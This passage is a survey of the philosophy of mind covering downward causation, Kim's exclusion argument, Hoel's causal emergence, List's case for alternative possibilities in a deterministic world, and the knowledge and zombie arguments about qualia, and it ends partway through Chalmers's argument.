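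This is true, but the other players' hands don't affect hers. The order of the deck and the dealer's movements put every card where it is, and the constraint is a fact about the resulting arrangement. The membrane around a sodium ion, by contrast, does change where the ion goes, but it does so through electrical forces between particles. Van Gulick's kind of downward causation is real and compatible with everything a reductionist believes about particles.

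Murphy grants that her account is compatible with determinism in the brain. She thinks that libertarians and compatibilists are arguing about the wrong issue, and that people should worry about reduction instead. She and the neuropsychologist Warren Brown hold that people have free will if they can use a concept of the good to evaluate what moves them to act. People could have that ability in a deterministic world, so the account is effectively compatibilist. It also doesn't answer the consequence argument, which starts from the *complete* state of the world in the distant past and applies whether causes run from parts to wholes, from wholes to parts or both.

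### Wacome's reply

Wacome thinks Murphy's examples establish only that mental kinds are not physical kinds. Pizzas are not a physical kind either. They are hard to define in physical terms, but they still cool, fall and burn as physics predicts.

Murphy relies heavily on the experiment with the electric shocks, in which a person who expects ice feels cold and one who expects heat feels a burn. She argues that no finite list of brain states could define "expecting cold", because so many different things can produce the expectation, such as a tray of ice cubes on the counter or a remark by the experimenter. She concludes that psychology needs the concept of expectation and that neuroscience cannot replace it.

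Wacome replies that even if the shock sets off the same kind of brain event in both people, each person's sensation may still be the particular brain event in that person, with the same causes. He compares this to a computer in which two exactly similar hardware events do different jobs because different software is running.

It is a little strange to say that two brain events could be exactly alike when one is a feeling of cold and the other a feeling of heat. A physicalist might prefer to identify each sensation with a larger event that includes the person's expectation. Wacome's argument doesn't depend on identifying mental events with single brain events. He imagines a man, Mike, who is thinking about bananas. The thought may depend on activity spread so widely across Mike's brain that no single brain event is the thought. Mike still can't switch to thinking about beer without some change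 in his brain, and his brain is subject to natural law.

Wacome finds it highly plausible that downward causation exists in some sense, since what he is thinking now will partly cause the state of his brain a few moments from now. But for a physicalist, his present thoughts are themselves physical events with physical causes, so he can't see how downward causation would provide the freedom that incompatibilists want. He also warns that a choice that is not a physical event may lack physical effects as well as physical causes.

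### The exclusion argument

Jaegwon Kim developed this worry into the best-known argument against non-reductive physicalism. Suppose a woman reaches for a cup because she wants coffee. Kim's argument is that the following claims cannot all be true:

1. **Efficacy:** her wanting coffee causes her arm to move.
2. **Closure:** the movement has a sufficient physical cause, such as a pattern of activity in her brain.
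3. **Distinctness:** her wanting coffee is not identical to that physical cause.
4. **Exclusion:** no event has two distinct sufficient causes at the same time, unless it is overdetermined, as a death is when two assassins' bullets arrive together and either would have killed.
5. **No overdetermination:** ordinary actions are not like that.

Closure implies that the brain activity is enough to move her arm. Her wanting coffee would be a second cause, given distinctness, but the last two claims leave no room for one, so her wanting coffee does nothing. Dualists can avoid this conclusion by denying closure, but physicalists can't easily do that. Kim recommended giving up distinctness, at least for beliefs and desires, which amounts to accepting reduction.

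Token identity allows this particular wanting to be this particular brain event. That seems to explain how the wanting could move her arm, but it leaves open which of the event's properties moved it. In an example of Fred Dretske's, a soprano's high note shatters a glass. The note is also a word with a meaning, but the glass would have broken whatever the word meant. Kim's followers suspect that the mental properties of a brain event likewise make no difference to what it causes.

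The exclusion premise is the easiest to doubt. It would be an odd coincidence if both assassins fired in time, because they act independently, but on any physicalist view the woman's brain activity guarantees her desire. Wilson (2024), in *Precis of Metaphysical Emergence*, defines an emergent phenomenon as one that depends on a material base but is distinct from it and has distinctive effects. Kim thought this combination impossible. One way to defend it is to say that a mental state has some of the causal powers of its physical base and no others. The two then don't compete as causes, because one is part of the other.

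Kim's argument also seems to prove too much. If it rules out causation by desires, it may also rule out causation by neurons, since neurons depend on molecules and molecules on atoms. Only whatever physics finds at the lowest level would then have causal power, and if there is no lowest level, nothing would cause anything.

### Causes as whatever makes a difference

A more popular reply is to reject the view of causation behind the exclusion premise. According to the philosopher James Woodward, X is a cause of Y if intervening to change X, without affecting Y in any other way, would change Y. Experimenters look for causes in this way, and his definition doesn't require a cause to push anything.

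In *Causal Emergence 2.0* (2025), the neuroscientist Erik Hoel gives the example of a thermostat that reads 20°C. The exact positions and speeds of all the particles in the room are enough to predict the reading, but they aren't necessary for it, since countless other arrangements would have produced the same reading. A different temperature, however, would have changed it. So the temperature is the better answer to what caused the reading.

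Christian List and Peter Menzies applied this idea to the mind in 2009. Suppose the woman's desire for coffee consists in a certain pattern of firing in her brain. If one neuron had fired a millisecond later, the pattern would have been slightly different, but she would still have wanted coffee and reached for the cup. If she hadn't wanted coffee, she wouldn't have reached for it. So it was the desire, rather than that exact pattern, that made the difference. List and Menzies conclude that the exclusion principle is not true in general, and that where it does hold, the mental cause can exclude the neural one. Their argument works only if the effect doesn't depend on exactly how the brain realises the desire, which scientists have to find out case by case.

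Some critics object that nobody could intervene on a desire while holding everything in the brain fixed, because a change in the desire requires a change in the brain. Woodward answers that an experimenter should hold fixed only what could vary independently of the desire. That seems right, since we can test whether a room's temperature affects a thermostat without keeping the air molecules at their old speeds.

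Ohmura and Kuniyoshi, in *Avoiding Epiphenomenalism in Theories of Consciousness*, go further and separate causation from physical determination altogether. They argue that the laws of physics describe how one state follows another, but not which events are causes. They propose a model in which a system's large-scale states act on its parts. But they also require that, when the model is translated into purely physical terms, physical states alone determine later physical states.

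Their requirement shows how far this kind of reply goes. It gives a good account of how the woman's desire can cause her to reach for the cup even though she is wholly physical, and so it deals with the fear that minds do nothing. It does not loosen the hold of physics on what she does. The consequence argument never uses the word "cause". It needs only the claim that the past and the laws entail her action, and a theory of causation can't change what entails what. (List has a separate argument, that she has alternatives at the level of psychology even if her particles have none.)

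### Effective information

In *When the map is better than the territory* (2016), Hoel also tried to prove mathematically that a higher level can have more causal power than the level beneath it, using a quantity called effective information. To measure it, an experimenter puts a system into each of its possible states equally often and records what state follows. Effective information is how much knowing the starting state reduces her uncertainty about the next one, measured in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question with equal odds.

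A hypothetical system has four states, A, B, C and D. If it is in A, B or C, its next state is A, B or C, each with a probability of one third. If it is in D, it stays there.

- **Before she knows the starting state:** each of the four states has a probability of one quarter of coming next, so her uncertainty is log₂4 = 2 bits.
- **Once she knows it:** if the system started in A, B or C, three next states are equally likely and her uncertainty is log₂3 ≈ 1.58 bits. If it started in D, her uncertainty is zero. The average is ¾ × 1.58 ≈ 1.19 bits.
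- **Effective information:** 2 − 1.19 ≈ 0.81 bits.

If we group A, B and C into a single state called "moving" and rename D "still", a moving system always keeps moving and a still one always stays still. If the experimenter starts it in each state equally often, her uncertainty falls from 1 bit to zero, so the effective information is 1 bit. *Dynamical Reversibility and A New Theory of Causal Emergence based on SVD* (2024) reports the same figures, 0.81 for the original states and 1 for the grouped ones. Hoel calls this gain causal emergence. If more states join the random group, the figure for the original states shrinks towards zero while the figure for the grouped ones stays at 1 bit.

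The trouble is that the experimenter ran two different experiments. With four states, she started the system in D a quarter of the time. With two, she started it in D half the time. If she uses the same starting probabilities at both levels, the gain disappears:

| Starting probabilities | Four states | Two-state summary |
|---|---|---|
| ¼ each for A, B, C and D | 0.81 bits | 0.81 bits |
| ⅙ each for A, B and C, ½ for D | 1 bit | 1 bit |
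| Hoel's method: equal at each level separately | 0.81 bits | 1 bit |

This is true in general, by a theorem of information theory. For fixed starting probabilities, a summary can never carry more information about the future than the full description does.

Aaronson criticised Hoel's theory in a blog post, *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn't)*, describing its claim as the "amazing discovery that scientific reductionism is false". Hoel replied in *a primer on causal emergence* that Aaronson had misunderstood the theory. Some critics object to the theory's equal starting probabilities. Hoel defends them by arguing that experimenters treat each level on its own terms. Someone who tests a light switch, for example, compares "up" with "down", and doesn't give "up" extra weight if more arrangements of atoms count as up. This is a sensible way to test a switch, but less sensible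 as a way to compare the switch with its atoms, because the comparison then reflects the change of experiment between the two levels.

Eberhardt and Lee (2022), in *Causal Emergence*, object that Hoel's higher-level interventions are ambiguous. The ambiguity is harmless in the four-state system, because A, B and C all have the same effects and an experimenter can use any of them to set the system "moving". But Hoel also allows groups whose members have different effects, and then the effect of setting the system to the grouped state depends on which member the experimenter chooses.

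In *Causal Emergence 2.0*, Hoel accepts that the theory should not depend on assumed starting probabilities, and he replaces effective information with a new measure. It combines determinism, which is how reliably each state leads to one particular next state, and specificity, which is how far different states lead to different results. Each runs from 0 to 1, and the score is their sum minus 1. When the states at each level are equally likely to start with, the four-state description scores 0.41 and the summary scores 1. If the four states are equally likely and the summary's states take the matching probabilities of ¾ and ¼, the summary scores 0.81, still above 0.41.

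The revised result still holds despite the objection, because the new score divides the old effective information by the most that a system with that number of states could have. That maximum is 2 bits for four states and 1 bit for two, so the same 0.81 bits gives a score of 0.41 for the four states and 0.81 for the two-state summary. The summary is more efficient because it leaves out distinctions that don't affect what happens next. That is a good reason for scientists to use it, and it may be why psychology is more useful than particle physics for explaining why someone went to the zoo, but it doesn't mean the summary contains a cause that was missing from the four states.

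Hoel says that his higher levels are fully reducible to the lower ones. He also accepts that causal emergence vanishes if the lowest level has no randomness and no two of its states lead to the same result. He thinks that only a model of the entire universe could meet these conditions, and that causation makes no sense there because nobody could intervene from outside, but the consequence argument is about the entire universe.

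Jansma and Hoel (2025), in *Engineering Emergence*, extend the method to every way of grouping a system's states, of which there are 4,140 for a system with eight states. They suggest that human freedom requires psychology to be one of the levels that contribute to the workings of the brain and body. A compatibilist can welcome this as a way of saying that people's reasons matter to what they do. It doesn't help an incompatibilist, because Jansma and Hoel calculate the behaviour of every higher level from that of the lowest one.

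### Whether known physics leaves a gap

If strong emergence were true, minds would have causal powers that did not follow from the physics of their parts, and a person's decision could move particles in her brain in ways that physics alone would not predict. The physicist Sean Carroll argues that this is very unlikely. A brain consists of particles and fields, such as electrons, quarks and photons, and quantum field theory makes definite predictions about them, if only of probabilities. Physicists have tested the theory at energies far higher than any in a brain. There may well be undiscovered particles and forces, but Carroll argues that experiments would already have detected any that interacted with ordinary matter strongly enough to affect a brain.

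Carroll and Parola put the point as a dilemma. Either the theory predicts correctly what the particles in a brain do, in which case nothing is strongly emergent in the relevant sense, or it predicts wrongly, in which case the theory is wrong or incomplete. They also describe what the second possibility would look like. The law for an electron would need an extra term:

change in the electron = effect of its own state + effect of other particles + σ × (effect of a new large-scale variable)

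The factor σ would be zero in a physics laboratory, where only a few particles interact at a time, and non-zero when particles were arranged as a brain. The new variable could be something mental that the particles do not determine. Particle physicists could then test their theory for ever without finding an error. Carroll and Parola consider this coherent, but see no reason in physics to believe it. Such a law would have to avoid producing runaway instabilities or violating conservation of energy by more than experiments allow.

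*What is emergence, after all?* dismisses strong emergence in consciousness as outside the scope of scientific method. This seems hasty, because a law with an extra term for strong emergence makes different predictions from a law without one. The idea is therefore at worst a bad scientific hypothesis.

Nancy Cartwright, a philosopher of science, doubts that we can infer much from the success of physics in laboratories about what happens outside them. She borrows an example from Neurath, in which the wind blows a banknote about a square in Vienna. Physicists can predict the fall of a coin, but nobody has a model that predicts where the banknote will land. Cartwright argues that the laws of physics hold only in the absence of causes they leave out, and that physicists design their experiments to exclude such causes. Goff uses this idea to make room for free will. The law of gravity implies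 that a pin will fall if nothing else acts on it, so a magnet that holds the pin up does not break the law. Likewise, if a person's choice moved particles in her brain, it would be one more cause, and the laws would still be true.

Goff's logic is sound, because a law about what happens in the absence of other causes can't show that there are none. But the banknote is weak evidence for extra causes, since physicists can explain its unpredictability by the turbulence of the air, which nobody can measure well enough. When extra causes do act, they also have measurable effects, as when a magnet keeps a pin from falling. So Goff's reply makes the dispute a factual one about whether particles in brains do anything that the known forces would not make them do.

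A physicalist who accepts this reply has to give up causal closure, which is false if a choice that does not follow from anything physical changes the chances of a physical event. Murphy wants to keep both physicalism and the laws of neurobiology, so she can't use Goff's kind of downward causation. The kind she defends leaves physical determination in place.

There is little direct evidence on whether known physics fully describes conscious beings. The physicist Don Page (2020), in *Possible Superluminal Propagation inside Conscious Beings*, writes that reading Carroll helped him realise that "we have virtually no direct evidence" on this question. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley's 1952 equations describe nerve impulses very well without any mental variable. But Hodgkin and Huxley fitted the equations to measurements on squid nerve fibres, and a strong emergentist can say that a dissected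 squid nerve has no thoughts that could affect its impulses.

An experimenter could look for the extra term by comparing the same type of ion channel in a dish and in the brain of an animal making a decision. She would match the voltage, temperature and chemistry, then check whether the channel opened more or less often than those conditions predict. If it did, and the difference tracked what the animal was deciding and disappeared under anaesthesia, that would be strong evidence for a new kind of cause. The test would be hard to run. If the mind raised a channel's chance of opening from 50% to 50.1%, she would need about 2.25 million observations for the difference to reach three standard deviations, and a tiny undetected difference in chemistry could produce the same result.

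If the experiment found nothing, that would count against strong emergence, but only for effects large enough for the experiment to detect. For now, Carroll's side has the stronger argument, because electrons obey the same laws in metals, stars and test tubes, and nobody has given a reason from physics why brains should be an exception. The reasons people do give come mainly from experience itself and from the conviction that they are free.

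## Alternative possibilities at the level of the person

Christian List argues in *The Naturalistic Case for Free Will* that a person can have real alternatives even if physics allows only one future. Suppose again that a woman orders coffee in a deterministic world. On List's view she could have ordered tea, because her thoughts, wishes and character at that moment were compatible with either order. This is a stronger claim than that she would have ordered tea if she had wanted to. He calls his position "compatibilist libertarianism", because he agrees with libertarians that free will requires real alternatives and with compatibilists that physical determinism does not rule out free will.

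### Three conditions and three challenges

List defines free will by three conditions. He holds that each is necessary and that together they are enough. People who think science has refuted free will challenge each one.

| Condition | Challenge | List's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Intentional agency: the person acts on goals and beliefs | Neuroscience will replace talk of goals and beliefs | Nobody can explain human behaviour without them |
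| Alternative possibilities: more than one action is open to her | The past and the laws of physics allow only one | They allow only one *physical* future, which leaves several actions possible for the person |
| Causal control: her intentions cause her actions | Her brain causes them, and her intentions are by-products | Her intentions make the difference to what she does |

To defend intentional agency, he imagines asking one taxi driver to take him to Victoria Station and another to take him to King's Cross. Describing the two journeys in terms of neurons and particles would be enormously complicated and would hardly reveal what they had in common. But anyone can explain both by saying that each driver understood where the passenger wanted to go and meant to take him there.

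He defends causal control with the difference-making account of causes that he developed with Menzies. He adds that the early brain activity in Libet's experiments probably did not cause the movements, partly because people can still call off a movement after the activity has begun.

People could have goals, and their intentions could cause their actions, even if nobody ever had an alternative. The second condition therefore needs its own argument, and most of List's critics focus on it.

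### How one physical future can leave two options

Coarse-graining means treating many detailed states as a single, less detailed one. For example, the same temperature can describe many arrangements of the molecules in a room. List applies this idea to minds. Many arrangements of particles in a woman's brain could realise the same psychological state, such as wanting a hot drink and being undecided between tea and coffee.

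Suppose that only two detailed physical states, micro-states a1 and a2, can realise that psychological state, A. The laws of physics always lead her to order tea if she is in a1 and coffee if she is in a2.

| Her state at noon | What can follow |
|---|---|
| Micro-state a1 | Tea |
| Micro-state a2 | Coffee |
| Psychological state A | Tea or coffee |

In this example, the physics is deterministic because each micro-state has only one continuation, while the psychology is indeterministic because the psychological state A has two. Supervenience holds, since every psychological difference in the example comes with a physical one.

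List concludes that determinism is always relative to a level of description. An event is physically possible if the laws allow it given the complete micro-state. An action is "agentially possible" if it is compatible with the agent's psychological state and surroundings, as our best theory of human behaviour describes them. It has to fit her whole psychological history up to that moment, not just her latest thought.

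The mathematics is correct, and it applies to far more than minds. In the doubling map, the exact starting number fixes every later step. But suppose an observer records only the number's first binary digit at each step, which shows whether the number is below or above one half. Whatever digits she has recorded so far, the next could be 0 or 1, so the map is indeterministic for first digits even though it is deterministic for exact numbers.

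### Whether the human sciences need real options

The example shows only that determinism in physics does not guarantee determinism in psychology. To show that people really have alternatives, List gives an indispensability argument:

1. Our best explanations of human behaviour depict people as agents who choose between alternative possibilities and control what they do. These explanations cannot do without this picture, and it is compatible with the rest of science.
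2. If our best explanations of something cannot do without a property, and the property is compatible with the rest of science, we have good provisional grounds for taking it to be real.
3. So we have good provisional grounds for taking agency, alternative possibilities and control to be real.

Physicists believe in particles and forces for the same sort of reason. List also compares free will to unemployment, which is real but does not appear in quantum mechanics. He accepts that science could show that people lack this kind of free will, if our best theories of behaviour became deterministic at the level of psychology.

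The philosopher Gideon Rosen asked whether these theories need real alternatives or only alternatives that people imagine they have. In reply, List says that decision theorists already separate the two. They distinguish the options a person has from her "consideration set", the options that get her attention. For example, a shopper can have an option that she never thinks of.

This answers Rosen, but premise 1 can be read another way. When an economist says that tea was an option, he may mean only that it was on the menu, the woman could afford it, and she would have got it if she had asked. List rejects this conditional sense of "could" as watered down, but it seems to be enough for the economist's explanation. So the premise might be true in the conditional sense even though the conclusion requires the stronger one.

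### The micro-state she was in

If the woman ordered coffee, her micro-state at noon was a2. Tea was a possible continuation of A only because a1 could also have realised A, and she was not in a1.

Gebharter (2020), in *Free will as a higher-level phenomenon?*, argues against List that an agent in a deterministic world has only one possible action. In his example, three micro-states have probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. The second and third realise the same psychological state but lead to different actions. Given only that psychological state, the probabilities of the two actions are 0.3/0.8 = 37.5% and 0.5/0.8 = 62.5%, so both seem open. But in a deterministic world, the past has fixed which micro-state the system is in. That micro-state should have a probability of 1 and the others 0, which leaves only one possible action. Gebharter concludes that the intermediate probabilities reflect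 ignorance of the micro-state. They could explain why a person feels free, but they don't establish that she is free, which was List's aim.

List replies that this objection only repeats that physics is deterministic, which he has already granted. Whether psychology is deterministic depends on what follows from psychological states, so facts about a2 are irrelevant.

He is right about his definition, but a claim about a kind of state does not settle what was possible on one occasion. If some scratch cards of a given design win and others lose, then a card of that design may win. But the card in someone's hand can't win if the printer has already put a losing symbol under the foil. Similarly, "a person in state A may order tea" can be true even if this woman could not have ordered tea at noon.

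Ordinary speech does not clearly favour List either. In *Free will, determinism, and the right levels of description*, Menges (2021) imagines Afia, a physicist who once hesitated between physics and law. The question of whether she could have become a lawyer might be about her talents, or about whether a career in law was consistent with her earlier state of mind, which is List's sense. It might also be about whether any course of events that would have made her a lawyer was accessible to her. In a deterministic world, the answer to this last question is no, and Menges sees no reason to think the question less natural than List's.

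Wright (2022), in *Compatibilist Libertarianism*, argues that people ordinarily take physical facts to limit what they can do. A man in London thinks on Friday night that he could visit a friend in Manchester on Saturday, but he stays at home. Wright's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. If determinism is true, the atoms of the man's body could not have been anywhere but London on Saturday.
2. If his atoms could not have been elsewhere, his body could not have been elsewhere.
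3. If his body could not have been elsewhere, he could not have gone to Manchester.

List has to resist step 2, which moves from physical possibility to possibility for an agent. Wright admits that the step would beg the question if nothing else supported it, but he thinks it is part of how people understand their relation to their bodies. Physicalists will find the step especially hard to reject. List can still say that, in the agential sense, the man could have gone, because his state of mind on Friday was compatible with going. But going would have required his atoms to start in a different arrangement, so List is no longer holding the physical past fixed.

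### Coarse descriptions, coins and the weather

A common objection is that this openness results only from describing the world coarsely. Christian List replies that it is good scientific practice to treat the properties at each level as real if explanations need them. He also argues that there may be no lowest level at which to ask whether the world is "really" deterministic. In 2015 he and Marcus Pivato showed that an endless series of levels, alternating between deterministic and indeterministic, is logically coherent.

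The openness is a fact about the world, since even someone who knew every micro-state would find that A is sometimes followed by tea and sometimes by coffee. But the endless series doesn't help List much. Below every indeterministic level there would be a deterministic one, and its past states would fix what happens at all the levels above it. An incompatibilist could still object that the past and the laws settle what the woman will order.

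The comparison with unemployment has a similar limit. The word "unemployment", like "pencil", appears in no law of physics, but in a deterministic world the physical facts would still settle long in advance who will be unemployed next year.

Coarse-graining also implies that things that make no choices have alternative possibilities. The description "someone has tossed a coin fairly hard" is compatible with both heads and tails, even if the exact forces on the coin allow only one. Likewise, a weather report can leave open whether there will be storms next week. Wright makes the point with a machine that fires atoms at a slit. A red light comes on if an atom goes through, and a green light comes on if it hits the surface around the slit. The machine is deterministic, but tiny differences between firings produce different results. Wright argues that on List's account, the green light was possible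 even on an occasion when the red one came on. But if a detector had shown just after release that the atom would go through, few people would still say that the green light could come on.

List replies that the indeterminism of a coin or a gas, which is a matter of chance, differs in kind from that of a person, which is a matter of having options. A coin also has no goals or intentions, so it fails the other two conditions and has no free will.

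This shows that List's definition does not make coins free, but not that a person's alternatives amount to more than a coin's. If having an option just means that one's coarse state has several continuations, the coin has alternatives in the same sense. If it means more, the example with a1 and a2 doesn't show that the extra part is compatible with determinism, because the example contains only continuations.

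Artificial intelligence is a harder test of whether the definition is too permissive. *Can AI systems have free will?* (List, 2025) applies the three conditions to AI systems and concludes that one could have free will, even if its algorithms were deterministic and it was not conscious. List does not say whether any existing system qualifies. To exclude thermostats and chess computers, he says we should attribute free will to a system only if treating it as an agent that makes choices explains its behaviour clearly better than not doing so. A chess computer fails this test, in his view, because a rule that assigns one move to each position explains its play just as well. The test would also exclude coins and storms, so the account is less permissive than coarse-graining alone would make it. But every deterministic program has a rule of that kind, including those complex enough to pass. The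 complex ones differ in that people can't use the rule in practice, which seems to depend partly on people's abilities. List does say that a good explanation is only evidence of agency, not what agency consists in, and that moral responsibility requires a capacity for moral thought as well as free will.

### Luck and blame

List faces the luck objection because he requires a choice to be open right up to the moment of choosing. Alfred Mele argues that, given the same psychological state, some micro-states might lead the woman to do what she has most reason to do, and others might lead her to do something else. She has no control over which micro-state she is in.

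List answers that her order is not just luck if three conditions hold: she endorses coffee and chooses it on that basis, she could have chosen tea, and her intention makes the difference to what she orders. These can all be true together, and the first and third are good reasons to call the order hers, but compatibilists can already accept both. List adds that she could have chosen tea, which on his account means that a different micro-state, compatible with the same thoughts, would have led her to tea. It is hard to see how that increases her control.

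Menges uses two cases to test whether being able to do otherwise, in List's sense, affects whether someone deserves blame. Charlie, a physicist, wants to win the Nobel Prize before his rival Afia does. He has doubts about killing her, but he does it. A different micro-state could have realised his original desire and would have led him to spare her. Dadi has the same thoughts and commits the same murder, but through no fault of his own, only one micro-state could have realised each of his mental states. Charlie could therefore have done otherwise in List's sense, while Dadi couldn't. Menges finds it implausible that only Charlie deserves blame, since there is no morally relevant difference between the two.

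Someone who thinks blame always requires alternatives will have to excuse the murderer in some pair of cases like this. But the excuse is particularly weak here, because it depends entirely on whether Dadi's brain could have realised the same desire in another way.

Wright gives a more general reason to doubt that List's alternatives are the ones that matter for blame. Explaining a practice is different from justifying it. An anthropologist can explain an ancient religious ritual without giving anyone a reason to perform it. Likewise, economists and psychologists may need to treat people as having options in order to explain what they do, but they do not try to establish who deserves blame. Wright notes that Elzein and Pernu (2017) make a similar criticism in *Supervenient freedom and the free will deadlock*. They conclude that theories like List's do not end the stalemate between compatibilists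 and incompatibilists.

In *Free Will*, a 2020 debate with List and Clark, the philosopher Gregg Caruso also objected that people do not control the origins of their character and motives. This is a problem for compatibilists in general, and coarse-graining doesn't reduce it.

### Holding only the psychological past fixed

In *Supervenient fixity and agential possibilities*, Sekatskaya and Gebharter (2024) argue that List's theory is consistent only as a form of compatibilism. The consequence argument holds the whole past fixed, down to the last particle. They suggest fixing the laws and the *psychological* past, and letting the physical details vary. The woman could then have ordered tea, because there is a possible world with the same laws where she has had exactly the same thoughts, her particles have had a slightly different history, and she orders tea. In *A Critique of Compatibilist-Libertarianism*,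 Peck likewise argues that List still relies on a hypothetical sense of "possible".

Sekatskaya and Gebharter's version has an advantage over the older conditional analysis, which implies that the man with a pathological aversion to red sweets could have taken one. If we hold his psychology fixed, he keeps the aversion, and presumably no arrangement of his particles that preserves it leads him to choose a red sweet.

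Sekatskaya and Gebharter also require that a free act fit the reasons the person was weighing. Suppose the woman is deciding between tea and coffee, and one micro-state compatible with her deliberation would make her hand pick up a glass of vodka because of a neurological disorder. Vodka is then a possible continuation, but taking it would not be a free act. They acknowledge that nothing in her psychology settles in advance whether she will order tea or coffee. They regard this as a drawback that comes with any view on which she could have chosen differently with the same thoughts.

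An incompatibilist will object that the woman cannot change the past of her particles any more than the past of her thoughts. *Probabilistic supervenience and agential possibilities* (Gebharter and Sekatskaya, 2025) considers modifying supervenience instead. If her physical state made her psychological state only probable, a2 might not settle what she orders. But she could then differ mentally from an exact physical duplicate, which physicalism as usually defined rules out.

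## Qualia and physicalist accounts of them

The two best-known arguments against physicalism concern qualia, the felt qualities of experience. One is about a scientist who knows every physical fact about colour vision but seems to learn something when she first sees red. The other is about creatures that are physically identical to us but feel nothing. Physicalists have replied that the scientist gains only a skill, or only a new way of thinking about a fact she already knew, or that qualia are an illusion. How much room these replies leave for qualia depends partly on how qualia are defined.

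### Modest and strong senses of "qualia"

Tasting a lemon feels different from tasting chocolate. In the modest sense, qualia are the ways experiences feel to the people who have them. In the strong sense, they are properties an experience has in itself, apart from its causes and effects. The person having the experience knows these properties directly and cannot be wrong about them. Nobody else can observe them, and no description of what the experience does can capture them.

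C. I. Lewis used the word "qualia" in 1929 for properties of sense-data, the inner, non-physical pictures that some philosophers thought people were aware of when they looked at the world. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Qualia*, the word later lost most of its connection with that theory and came to mean just what experience is like. But Dennett uses the word in a strong sense when he denies that qualia exist. Michael Tye, who revised the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Qualia* in September 2025, advises caution about such denials, because someone can reject qualia in a strong sense and still accept them in a modest one.

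Some philosophers define qualia as non-physical, and physicalists have little hope of keeping qualia in that strong sense. The modest definition leaves open whether qualia are physical, so anyone who thinks they are non-physical needs to argue for that.

### Mary's black-and-white room

C. D. Broad gave an early version of such an argument in 1925. He imagined an archangel who could see the exact structure of ammonia and had unlimited mathematical skill. Broad thought the archangel could predict what ammonia would do to the lining of a human nose, but not what it would smell like.

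Jackson (1986), in *What Mary Didn't Know*, uses a scientist called Mary, who has spent her life in a black-and-white room. She has learnt every physical fact about the world from black-and-white books and television, including everything about how brains process colour. Then somebody lets her out and she sees a ripe tomato. The argument runs:

1. Before her release, Mary knows everything physical there is to know about other people.
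2. Her knowledge of other people is still incomplete at that point, since she discovers something new about them when she gets out.
3. So there are truths about other people that the physical account leaves out.

Jackson's argument is about what Mary learns of other people's experiences, because physicalists can agree that her own experience of red is new. Before her release, there were no facts about that experience for her to know. But other people had been seeing tomatoes all along, and she seems to discover what that was like for them. She does not seem to have missed a step in her reasoning either, since Jackson thinks that on seeing the tomato she will not say she could have worked it all out in her room.

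Paul Churchland objected that arguments of this kind shift between two senses of "knows". He held that Mary knew about brain states by description, as someone might know about Venice from books, and came to know about sensations by acquaintance. Jackson replied that his argument concerns what she knows, not how she knows it. Churchland also objected that lectures about non-physical qualia would have left her just as ignorant, so the argument would refute dualism too. Jackson answered that black-and-white lectures could tell her everything in physics but not everything about qualia.

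That answer relies on the assumption that people can learn every physical fact from books and lectures, an assumption Torin Alter questioned in 1998. If some physical facts can't be learnt that way, premise 1 is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Qualia: The Knowledge Argument* gives the natural reply that it is then hard to say what makes those facts physical. Non-reductive physicalists already accept that many truths can't be translated into physics, but this doesn't help much with Mary. Nobody can define "pizza" in terms of quarks, but someone who knew what a pizza was and where all the quarks were could work out where the pizzas were. Mary apparently can't work out what red looks like from the physical facts she knows.

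Dennett rejects premise 2. He thinks someone who knew *everything* physical about colour would know what to expect. If Mary's captors tried to trick her with a blue banana, she would notice at once that the colour was wrong. This is possible, but she might recognise blue from its effects on her without having known beforehand how it would look.

Jackson has since changed his mind about the knowledge argument. In *Postscript on Qualia*, he says it fails because enough information about the physical nature of our world would, in principle, allow someone to deduce the redness of our reds, though he accepts that this doesn't seem to be the case.

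### The ability reply

David Lewis and Laurence Nemirow agreed that Mary gains something important, but argued that she gains the abilities to recognise red by sight, imagine it and remember it, rather than knowledge of a fact. Similarly, someone who has read everything about bicycles gains a skill when she first manages to ride one, even though she already knew every fact about them. If they are right, Premise 2 is false, because Mary already knew all the facts about other people.

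Lewis argued by elimination that knowing what an experience is like is a set of abilities. In his view, the only alternative was that it is a special kind of information, which would be incompatible with physicalism. Since the abilities explain everything that this information would, he thought we should prefer them. This gives physicalists a reason to accept the reply, but it won't persuade anyone who is still deciding whether physicalism is true.

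Tye objects that people can know what an experience is like without having the abilities. Someone staring at a rose of a very specific shade, red-17, knows what it is like to see that shade. But human memory is not precise enough for her to recognise red-17 later, to tell it from red-18, or to imagine it. Earl Conee's example of Martha suggests that people can also have an ability without the knowledge. Martha has never seen cherry red, but she is very good at visualising shades that lie between two she has seen. She knows that cherry red is midway between burgundy red and fire red, so she can imagine it, but she doesn't know what it is like to see it until she imagines it.

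Lewis's defenders could add to the list of abilities. Someone looking at the rose, for example, can match its colour against a sample held next to it. But she seems able to do this *because* she knows how the rose looks, so the ability doesn't obviously explain the knowledge.

Jackson has a different objection. He imagines that Mary, after seeing the tomato, remembers a lecture on scepticism about other minds. She wonders whether she knows what tomatoes look like to other people, and eventually decides that she does. Her abilities don't change while she is wondering, so she must be wondering about something else, apparently a fact.

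Martine Nida-Rümelin uses a story about Marianna to separate the ability to recognise and imagine a colour from factual knowledge. Marianna leaves a black-and-white room for one that contains coloured chairs, tables and abstract paintings, but nothing that shows her what colour the sky is. She can now recognise and imagine blue. She then sees a red, a blue, a green and a yellow slide, and wonders which of them looks the way the sky looks to most people. She finds out only when she goes outside, although she already had the relevant abilities.

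A physicalist can answer that Marianna discovers an ordinary physical fact about which slide puts her brain into the state that the sky produces in other people. She could have learned this from a brain scanner. That seems right, but the physicalist then concedes that she can think of the brain state in two ways, as the state the scanner detects and as *this* colour. Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson bring the ability reply closer to this position by arguing that knowing how to do something is knowing a fact, namely that a certain way of doing it works. Yuri Cath suggests that Lewis's supporters can accept this if Mary already knew the fact theoretically and now knows it practically.

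### From conceivable zombies to possible ones

A philosophical zombie is an exact physical duplicate of a person but has no experiences. If a woman smells roasting coffee and says she loves it, her zombie twin makes the same sounds for the same physical reasons but does not experience the smell. Philosophers disagree about whether zombies are possible in a broad sense, in which the laws of nature could have been different. Hardly anyone thinks that zombies exist, and dualists can agree that the actual laws rule them out.

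Chalmers, in *The Two-Dimensional Argument Against Materialism*, lets P stand for every truth of microphysics and Q for a truth about experience, such as that someone is conscious. The simplest version of his argument is:

1. P without Q is conceivable.
2. If P without Q is conceivable, it is possible.
3. If P without Q is possible, physicalism is false.
4. So physicalism is false.

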